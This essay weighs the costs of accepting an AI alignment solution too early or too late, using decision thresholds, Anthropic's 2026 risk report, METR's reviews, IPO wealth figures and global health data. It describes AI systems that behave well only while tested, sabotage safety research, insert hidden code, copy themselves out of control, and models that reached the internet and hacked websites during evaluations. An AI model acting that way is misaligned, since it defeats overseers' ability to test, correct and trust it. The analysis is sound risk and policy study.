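# Who bears the cost when an AI alignment solution is accepted too early or too late

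## The two errors in accepting an alignment solution

AI alignment means making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people intend. An alignment solution is a method for achieving this in a powerful system, together with the evidence that the method works. That evidence is never complete, so somebody has to decide when a solution is good enough to rely on, and the decision can go wrong in two ways. People can rely on a solution that fails, which in the worst case kills everyone, or they can keep refusing one that works, while people whom powerful AI could have helped die or stay poor.

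The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, rests the case for worrying about the first outcome on two premises. The first is that engineers can build machines, perhaps soon, that are far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. The second is that such a machine may acquire other goals and put them above human welfare unless developers make sure it shares human values. He supports the second premise with theory (almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to preserve itself and gather resources) and with experiments in which current systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts. The likelihood of a catastrophe remains a matter of personal judgement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,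 put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Watching a system behave well does not prove that it is aligned. No finite number of tests covers every situation that a system will meet in use, and users of leading models have kept finding unexpected capabilities for months after release. A system that can recognise a test can also behave well until the test ends. Testers can then trust their results only if the system is not inclined to deceive them, which is part of what they are trying to find out. Häggström calls the procedure largely circular and, strictly speaking, useless. That goes too far for systems that have a limited ability to deceive and whose written reasoning people can still read, but the objection grows stronger as systems improve. A system might also misbehave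 only in special circumstances, such as when it is confident that nobody is testing it or has enough leverage to gain a lot, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Both circumstances may arise only after people have come to rely on the system.

### Acceptance, premature and belated

Accepting an alignment solution means deciding that it is good enough to rely on when building or deploying powerful AI. This differs from believing that the solution works. A company may deploy a system while doubting the solution, and a researcher may be convinced by a method that no company uses. Premature acceptance means accepting a solution that does not work, or accepting it before it works well enough. Belated acceptance means continuing to hold off on accepting a solution that already works.

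| | People accept the solution | People withhold acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The solution works | Powerful AI arrives and behaves as intended | Belated acceptance: people go without benefits they could safely have had |
| The solution does not work | Premature acceptance: people rely on a system that may act against them | People avoid the danger and go without the benefits |

A patient who dies during a delay is harmed by late acceptance only if a working solution already existed. If none did, accepting a broken one would not have provided safe help. Either error can also be made without fault. People who hold back a working solution because testing so far is limited are wrong about the solution, but they may have read the evidence correctly.

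The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Accepting a solution too early may lead to a visible disaster, or it may go unnoticed for years because the system is too weak to do much damage. Accepting one too late produces no event, and nobody can identify the particular patients whom an earlier system would have cured.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner made the classic argument about this risk in 1953, and Carl Hempel later named it. Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. He compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic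 ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The first needs much better evidence, because people die if it is false.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is, and can leave whoever acts on it to weigh the consequences of error. Even if this holds for pure research, the person deciding about deployment must still weigh those consequences, because they have to either deploy the system or not.

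A short calculation makes Rudner's point exact. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the solution works. Let *E* be the extra loss from accepting a solution that fails, compared with withholding acceptance, and *L* the extra loss from withholding acceptance from a solution that works, compared with accepting it. Accepting then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*E*, and withholding has one of *pL*. Accepting has the smaller expected loss when

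*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If the two errors are equally harmful, any probability above one half is enough. If premature acceptance is 99 times as harmful as belated acceptance, the probability has to exceed 99%. The calculation requires a value for *p*, and nobody has a reliable one for advanced AI. It also treats the choice as a one-time decision, but in practice people can wait for better evidence. Developers also face the choice again with each new model, and Häggström warns about this repetition. If they accept a 2% chance of extinction at every release, and the chances are independent, humanity has a slightly less than 50% chance of surviving 35 releases.

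The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) uses the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect to show that one error can be much worse than the other. Delaying the flight and then finding the engine sound is much better than taking off with an engine that fails, so the airline should ground the plane even if the evidence is too weak to prove a defect. Almost everyone agrees about the engine, partly because the delay does the passengers so little harm. But a delay in accepting a working alignment solution could lead to deaths, so people can disagree about which error is worse.

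The statistical names for the two errors can mislead, because which name applies depends on the hypothesis. A false positive, or type I error, is concluding that an effect exists when it does not. A false negative, or type II error, is missing an effect that does exist. In the engine example the effect is the defect, so flying with a bad engine is a false negative. Accepting a solution too early is also a false negative if the hypothesis is "this system is dangerous", but a false positive if the hypothesis is "this solution works".

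The choice of hypothesis matters in practice because scientific convention guards mainly against false positives and puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts an effect. If the hypothesis is that the AI is dangerous, a developer may deploy it as long as nobody has proved the danger. If the hypothesis is that the alignment solution works, the developer must wait for convincing evidence of safety. Häggström wants the second arrangement, with developers showing before deployment that the risk is small.

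The standards for believing a claim and for acting on it can also reasonably differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes toxicologists whose first studies of a new substance raise a suspicion of harm without proving it. The claim that the substance is harmful does not yet belong in a textbook, but a regulator may have good reason to restrict it anyway. Similarly, researchers may consider it an open question whether an alignment method works while a company has to decide this month whether to use it.

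People have made such decisions before with everyone's life at stake. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it very probably would not. In a 1946 report setting out the argument, three of them still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". We now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the people in charge of the test did not know that when they went ahead. Häggström sees a parallel in the release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI released the model after judging that it probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, while adding that the risks needed more research.

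### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

In 2026 acceptance often rests on a company's written argument that the risk from its own models is tolerable. Anthropic first attempted this in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models it had deployed by the summer of 2025. The report found a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that those models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the position on 15 July. In it the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's report also covered Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. Its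 staff already used the model heavily for coding and generating data, so the company had accepted it for internal work.

Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, even when the output looks harmless. The company then separates three sources of risk: misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment confined to particular contexts. For each source, the risk is the product of three factors:

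risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Nobody can measure these factors directly, so Anthropic makes a qualitative argument that they are small. It considers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden code that helps later models, and a model copying itself out of the company's control. Its central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against oversight without leaving traces. If that claim is false, many of the others are too, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument. The claims as stated support a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it was less sure of the reasoning as a whole.

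Mowshowitz agreed with the more cautious rating but thought several of the supporting arguments were weak. Ruling out eight dangers that Anthropic had thought of and prepared for is poor evidence about dangers it had not thought of. He also doubted that the company would notice misbehaviour as reliably as its argument requires. In its own evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found this out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

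METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted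 nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text.

Anthropic and METR agreed on the rating, but METR's reason for it lends little support to any alignment solution. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whether or not its alignment has worked, and that safety diminishes as models improve. Gains are also becoming harder to track. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

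Another problem is that some of the best evidence for accepting a system becomes available only after a company has accepted it. In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, METR (2026) based part of its confidence on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Who bears each cost

During those weeks of public use, people outside the company bore whatever risk the model posed. The calculation with *E* and *L* leaves this out because both are totals, regardless of whose losses they include. Suppose each error would do 100 units of harm. One group would bear 90 of the units from premature acceptance and 10 of those from belated acceptance, and a second group would bear the rest. For the two groups together, the threshold for acceptance is a 50% probability that the solution works. If each group counts only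 its own losses, the first group's threshold should be 90% and the second's should be 10%. At any probability in between, they will disagree about whether to accept the solution, even if they agree on every fact about it.

With alignment, the benefits and harms fall on several overlapping groups. Developers and their investors collect much of the early gain from accepting a solution, and developers usually make the decision. Early users are the first to get a new system's benefits and to encounter its faults. The sick and the old have the least time to wait for treatments that powerful AI might bring. The poor continue to suffer the effects of poverty while a working solution goes unused. Everyone else shares the danger of a catastrophe, mostly without having had any say. Häggström remarks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked very few, if any, of the world's eight billion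 people for permission to risk their lives.

Future people have no say either, and extinction would mean that they never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. If it is, it could outweigh everything else in the comparison, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, more than a million for every person alive today.

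## Who gains and who loses when acceptance comes too early

A failed alignment solution could kill billions of people who have never used AI, while the gains from accepting it early go first to a much smaller group.

### The size of the loss

Häggström calculates that if releasing a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which he considers a very high toll for a single product. This figure is an average over a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies and a near-certainty that no one does.

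Häggström does not treat this calculation as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, and decision theorists disagree about whether such reasoning is valid. Taken literally, it could also rule out ordinary activities such as crossing a street, which has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He gives the 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he does not call the risk forbidden on that basis alone or say how large a benefit would justify it.

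This doubt matters less for the risks that AI researchers discuss. A 1% chance is not tiny, and people routinely take precautions against much smaller ones. At 1%, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages. Those who disagree with him mostly dispute that probability, and few would object to multiplying it by the number of lives at stake.

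Counting future people makes the loss much larger. With Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only the 8 billion people now alive count. Häggström now considers this an impractical detour, because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. That seems right if the risk is anywhere near his own estimate, but counting future people could change the decision when the risk is very small. A medical AI with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction might well save more than 8,000 patients, and whether to release it could then depend on whether future people count.

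### Gains to developers and investors

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 gives a rough picture of who stands to gain. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each. They closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The largest gains went to Amazon and Google. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their combined stakes at about $316 billion and those of the seven founders at about $142 billion, or about $20 billion each. Each founder also sold shares worth about $280 million in the offering. The founders own a minority of the company but control 50.1% of the shareholder votes, so they can outvote all other shareholders, and they have very large fortunes that depend on the company's success.

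These sums reflect what investors expect from years of future products. They show who would benefit from acceptance, but not how much any one release is worth to them. They also change quickly. The shares had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November, and by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

*Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold roughly 956 million of the 980 million shares and existing shareholders sold the rest, so most of the money raised went to the company. Anthropic is unprofitable by standard accounting rules and has signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within 12 months. Commitments of this size make waiting expensive,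 because Anthropic will owe the money whether or not it considers its next model safe enough to sell.

Some of the wealth may reach other people. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has not announced when the fund will start paying out. If the founders and the company keep these promises, much of the gain will eventually go to charity. They will still choose the recipients, who will benefit more the higher Anthropic's share price climbs.

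### Gains to users

Users benefit as well. The working time that AI saves them is worth very roughly $2.7 trillion a year, more than Anthropic's first-day value. But most people are not users. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code, in a given period. Microsoft starts with usage data from its own software and adjusts for differences between countries in devices, internet access and population. The second-quarter figures come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next update.

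| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

More than four in five people of working age therefore did not use generative AI in the latest period. Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025 and about 1.78 times as likely in mid-2026.

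These averages make AI use in the poorest countries look higher than it is. They count someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day, and they group fairly prosperous countries in the Global South with very poor ones. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that in May 2025, ChatGPT visits per internet user in high-income countries were nearly 50 times those in low-income countries and 8 times those in lower-middle-income ones. That comparison excludes people without internet access, who make up about a third of the Global South's population. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*.

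A contrast between rich and poor countries understates the part middle-income countries have in this. *Strengthening AI Foundations* (World Bank, 2025) reports that they generated more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. Ownership is much more concentrated than use. High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but accounted for 87% of notable AI models and 91% of venture capital funding.

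Gains are also uneven within countries. In developing economies, a small group of professionals produces almost all of the value from using AI, while in rich countries more occupations share in it. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* that even in the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy, large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as firms overall.

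Sources disagree about whether this pattern will make the world more unequal. Anthropic (2026) found that income per person explains much of the difference between countries in how much people use Claude. The Decoder reports that in a later edition of the data, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. But *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objects to a Financial Times headline that presented Anthropic's January report as a warning that rich countries' greater use risks deepening inequality, and argues that the research does not really support that claim. Use is also an imperfect guide to benefit, since a farmer may gain more from one accurate forecast than an office worker gains from a week of help with emails.

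The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is optimistic about what poorer countries can gain from AI, and recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that run on basic phones and work with limited electricity and internet access. Such tools already help with medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. If the World Bank is right, many of the gains that matter most to poor people do not depend on developers accepting an alignment solution for a far more powerful system, so any argument for early acceptance on behalf of the poor has to rest on benefits that small AI cannot provide.

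### The private and the social calculation

Suppose the person deciding whether to deploy a system values their own life at $10 million, roughly the figure American government agencies use when deciding how much to spend to prevent a death. If deployment has a 1% chance of killing everyone, this person's expected loss is $100,000. If they count only their own interests, they should deploy whenever they stand to gain more than that. The same loss across 8 billion people comes to $800 trillion, more than six times the world's annual economic output.

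Setting $100,000 against $800 trillion makes the conflict look larger than it is, because the benefits can also reach billions of people. Let *N* be the number of people, *V* the value of a life, *r* the chance that everyone dies and *g* the average gain per person. The total gain exceeds the total expected loss when

*Ng* > *rNV*, which simplifies to *g* > *rV*.

The number of people cancels out when total gains are weighed against total losses, so a purely selfish person whose gain was exactly average would make the same choice as someone adding up the gains and losses of all humanity. The conflict arises because the people who decide can expect to gain far more than average.

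Someone who profits directly from an early launch could accept a much higher risk than the average person. ABC News notes that $1 trillion divided among everyone on Earth would be almost $122 each, so Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion would be about $213 each. For someone who values their life at $10 million, $213 compensates for a risk of death of about 1 in 47,000. An engineer who values their life at the same amount but expects to make $1 million from an early launch could accept a risk of 10%. Including users' gains would raise the average benefit, but even at $10,000 per person, the highest acceptable risk would be 0.1%, a hundredth of the engineer's.

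The dollar amounts are rough because economists derive the value of a life from how people respond to small risks, such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous work, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a figure based on it would value a poor farmer's life at less than an investor's. Using $10 million for everyone avoids this. Any lives that AI saves should count as gains at the same rate, so saving 80 million people would fully offset the $800 trillion.

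### Developers would die too

Developers have a real incentive to be careful, because they and their families would die with everyone else. Unlike a factory owner, who can move away from the river the factory pollutes, they could not escape human extinction. But this incentive only leads them to avoid risks that are bad for them, and a person with a lot to gain may accept a risk that is bad for almost everyone else. In an example of Häggström's, a taxi driver offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would be right to refuse, even though the driver would die too.

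The reply is stronger for very rich people than the calculation implies. A founder who already has $20 billion can do little more with $21 billion, and might well refuse a 1% chance of death for the extra billion. By this reasoning, founders could be more cautious than employees or smaller investors who have yet to make their fortunes. But building the most powerful technology in history also brings fame and influence, which people may still want long after they have enough money.

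The leaders of AI companies have also gone ahead while acknowledging the danger. OpenAI's Sam Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk at 10% to 25%. Häggström thinks four things contribute to their decision to continue: they think somebody else will build the technology anyway, they believe humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first, they are confident their staff will solve alignment in time, and they face short-term commercial pressure.

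Of the reasons a developer might accept a solution too early, only commercial pressure has much to do with greed. A developer who sincerely believes that a rival would be more reckless can value their own life highly and still accept a solution they have doubts about. An overconfident developer who thinks the risk is 0.1% when it is really 5% will fail to protect themselves or anyone else, however much they want to live.

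Governments could also accept too much risk out of concern for their own survival. A simple model of when to deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, shows how. Let *b* be the chance per year that some other disaster destroys humanity while it waits, and assume that a successful deployment would end all such dangers. Let *r* be the risk that deployment itself causes extinction, and let research reduce that risk at a rate *k*. Waiting a short time reduces the deployment risk in proportion to *kr*. It also exposes humanity to other disasters, at a cost in proportion to *b*(1 − *r*), since avoiding them matters only if the deployment would have succeeded. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which gives

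*r* = *b* / (*b* + *k*).

If research reduces the deployment risk by 10% a year and humanity's background risk is 0.1% a year, the highest deployment risk worth accepting is about 1%. For a government that cares mainly about its own country and sees a 1% chance each year that a nuclear war will destroy it, the limit rises to about 9%. An individual's own chance of dying within the year has a similar effect, which Bostrom has explored in a separate model.

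These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The model treats every successful outcome as equally good and counts only survival, leaving out people who suffer or die during the wait. But it is plausibly right that people have more reason to gamble when they face dangers that humanity as a whole does not.

In the same model, sharing a partial safety method could sometimes increase the risk. Suppose deployment has a 12% chance of causing extinction, so the government holds back, and a new method reduces this to 5%. The government now deploys, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. The method makes things worse only if the government would otherwise have held back for long enough. If research would soon have lowered the risk to 9% anyway, the government would have deployed then, so the method reduces the danger.

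### Catastrophes short of extinction

Extinction would kill everyone, although a child would lose more years of life than an old person. Many other failures would leave survivors. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Axios reported that he wrote "most people could die" if this happened. A less capable system might cripple infrastructure or help cause a pandemic without threatening humanity's survival. In such cases wealth can protect people, so the claim that developers share everyone's fate is much weaker.

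The COVID-19 pandemic shows how unequally a global disaster can harm people. The World Bank's *Poverty and Shared Prosperity 2022* estimates that the pandemic pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020, the largest one-year increase since monitoring began in 1990. The poorest 40% of the world's people lost an average of 4% of their income, twice the percentage lost by the richest 20%. A 4% loss can force someone living on about $2 a day to eat less.

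Much of the difference came from what governments could afford. Rich countries generally offset the whole effect on poverty with public spending and other emergency support. Upper-middle-income countries offset about half, and poorer countries barely a quarter.

If a widely used AI system failed in banks, hospitals and power grids, the direct damage might be greatest in the countries that use AI most, which are mostly rich. A pandemic that AI helped to cause would spread much as others have. In either case, people who have savings and live under solvent governments would probably recover more easily. Poor people could therefore bear a larger share of the harm from a survivable disaster than from extinction, even though they have so far received the smallest share of the gains from AI.

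### Present harms and present profits

Some critics think the debate about extinction itself serves the industry. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down, citing a danger to humanity. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) replies that such talk is a convenient way to avoid the harms AI is already causing. She points to military uses of AI and growing public opposition to data centres, and finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as that opposition was gaining support across party lines. She also notes that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

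Hubinger put the odds of extinction above 10% when Anthropic was weeks away from its share offering, and Axios reported that many people took his post for either a blunder or deliberate marketing. But influential researchers had been giving similar warnings for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Lennard's argument gives people good reason to distrust executives' motives, but it does not show that the risk is small, because a company can also profit from a true warning.

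Her point about present harms does affect the decision about acceptance, because some of those harms arise even if the alignment solution works. A data centre can pollute a town's water while the model inside it does what its users ask, and an army can use an obedient system to kill people. Such harms reduce *L*, the loss from withholding a solution that works, because accepting it would bring the harms along with the benefits. The smaller *L* is, the more certain people need to be that a solution works before they accept it.

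## Who loses when acceptance comes too late

People who want powerful AI soon think *L* is enormous, even after subtracting the harms that AI does when it works. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient, but the risk of going without it also builds up day by day, and success would bring many more years of good health. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure all diseases and make old people young again. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

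Some defenders of rapid development say that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including the parents and friends of those who call for one. People are already dying, whereas an AI catastrophe is only possible. As many people die every 15 months as died in the Second World War.

A day's delay would cause 170,000 deaths only if powerful AI could prevent every death, its treatments reached everyone, and nothing else would have saved the same people. None of these conditions fully holds, but delay could still cause a very large number of deaths.

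### Who dies each day

The total is accurate. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023) gives a United Nations figure of 63 million deaths in 2025, or about 173,000 a day. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) puts the total for 2023 at 61 million, or about 167,000 a day.

Most people who die are middle-aged or old. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, about 13,000 a day, and another 2.1 million people died between the ages of 5 and 24. Together these were roughly 11% of all deaths. Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, found that the average age at death rose from 46.8 in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023. For women it was 80.9 in the high-income region and 38.0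 in sub-Saharan Africa. The gap is partly due to Africa's much younger population, so a typical African woman can expect to live well beyond 38.

Chronic diseases cause about three quarters of all deaths. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* attributes 32% of deaths to diseases of the heart and blood vessels and 18% to cancer. Infectious diseases cause about 14%. WHO reports that dementia kills 2.1 million people a year and is now the third leading cause of death in high-income countries. The pattern in the poorest countries is very different. The figures on maternal deaths below come from the United Nations' *Ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages*.

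| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Communicable diseases (including maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions) among the ten leading causes of death, 2023 | 7 | 1 |
| Share of the world's births, 2024 | 17% | 10% |
| Share of the world's deaths under age five, 2024 | 31% | 1% |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, 2023 | 346 | 10 |

A count of deaths gives a newborn's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's. When Naghavi and colleagues counted years of life lost instead, conditions of newborn babies ranked first among all causes, even though far more people die of heart disease.

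### How many deaths new science could prevent

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, about 16,000 would then die each day, over 90% fewer than now. To reach that rate, medicine would have to stop or reverse ageing, which nobody has yet done in humans.

Curing diseases one at a time would extend lives much less than treating ageing itself. An 80-year-old who survives cancer may die of a stroke at 83, and demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. The largest estimates of the harm from delay therefore depend on treatments for ageing. If AI produced only better treatments for particular diseases, it would still postpone a great many deaths, but often by a few years each.

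New treatments also take time to test and manufacture. Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, which was exceptionally fast. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, chose the target for its treatment of a fatal lung disease in 2019. It did not publish results from a trial in 71 patients until 2025. Treatments for ageing could take even longer, because researchers may have to follow patients for many years to learn whether the treatments extend their lives. Bostrom accepts that, for this reason, AI systems just short of superintelligence would probably not reduce death rates quickly. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects well enough to shorten trials, but regulators would first need grounds to trust its predictions.

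The lag between accepting an alignment solution and treating patients affects who loses from a delay more than how many lose. Suppose a treatment reaches patients ten years after people accept a solution, and then prevents 10 million deaths a year. If acceptance slips from 2030 to 2031, the treatment arrives in 2041 instead of 2040, and 10 million people die in 2040 who would otherwise have lived. Patients who die in 2030 would have died either way. The people with the most to lose from the delay are therefore those who will be seriously ill in 2040, many of whom are healthy today.

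This reasoning assumes that a delay in accepting the solution pushes back every later step by the same amount. If patients in a poor district cannot get the treatment until a clinic opens there in 2045, it makes no difference to them whether scientists invent it in 2035 or 2036.

### Whether new treatments reach the poor

Poor countries have often waited years for medicines that rich countries already had.

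| Treatment | First use in rich countries | Early coverage | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination drugs for HIV | 1996 | About 2% of people in need in sub-Saharan Africa, end of 2003 | About 77% of people with HIV worldwide, 2024 |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Licensed in the United States in 1981 | About 30% of infants worldwide, 2000 | More than 80% of infants worldwide, 2023 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | December 2020 | Fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries with a first dose, end of 2021 | About a third of people in low-income countries with a first dose, end of 2023 |

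Combination therapy cut American AIDS deaths by almost half in one year, but in 2000 it cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. African patients began to get the drugs in large numbers only after the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered them for about $350 in 2001 and foreign governments started to pay for treatment programmes. According to WHO, low-income countries had 62% fewer deaths from HIV and AIDS in 2023 than in 2000.

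Millions of Africans died of HIV while a working treatment existed elsewhere, so inventing a treatment does not mean that poor people will get it. But the treatment did eventually save millions of poor people, and if scientists had developed it five years later, Africans would probably have waited longer too. The delay from invention to use was much shorter for COVID-19 vaccines than for the hepatitis B vaccine. If that trend continues, a delay in invention will matter more to the poor than it used to.

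Governments can also delay acceptance. In the early 2000s, South Africa's government questioned whether HIV causes AIDS and held back antiretroviral drugs, even though strong evidence already supported them. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

Acceptance has also come late for much better reasons. By 2015 a trial in more than 15,000 African children had shown that the malaria vaccine RTS,S worked, but it also gave hints of extra meningitis cases and of higher mortality among girls. WHO asked for pilot programmes, which started in 2019 in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. They confirmed neither danger, and WHO recommended the vaccine in 2021. Deaths from causes other than injury fell by 13% among eligible children in the pilot areas. Children elsewhere who could have had the vaccine during those six years went without its protection because of a precaution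 that turned out to be unnecessary, although nobody knew that in 2015.

### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Many poor people die of conditions that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. UNICEF projects that 27.3 million children under five will die by 2030 if current trends continue. If every country had the average death rate of high-income countries, 17.4 million of those children would live. Saving them would require only the vaccines, skilled birth care, clean water and hospitals that rich countries already have.

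WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) likewise attributes most of these deaths to causes that proven, low-cost care can prevent. Yet the decline in child deaths has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. Lack of money is a large part of the problem. Health costs caused financial hardship for a quarter of the world's population in 2022, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026). Foreign aid is also shrinking, and *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* warns that the cuts will harm low-income countries most.

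The same is true of some chronic diseases. Health Policy Watch's *Global life expectancy sees post-COVID rebound* reports that early deaths from cardiovascular disease are much more common in Africa and parts of South-East Asia than in most developed countries. A better heart drug would therefore be useful in poor countries. But cheap pills for high blood pressure have existed for decades, and fewer than a quarter of people with the condition have it under control.

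Poor people can still benefit from new knowledge, because a discovery that is cheap and simple to use can make up for a lack of money. Oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of clean water, sugar and salts, has saved millions of children with diarrhoea whose families lived far from a hospital. Malaria remains the largest single killer of children between one month and five years old, partly because parasites have become resistant to drugs and new kinds of mosquito have spread. A one-dose cure that needed no refrigeration could help where clinics are scarce. Powerful AI might also make poor countries richer, which would let them pay for medicine that already exists.

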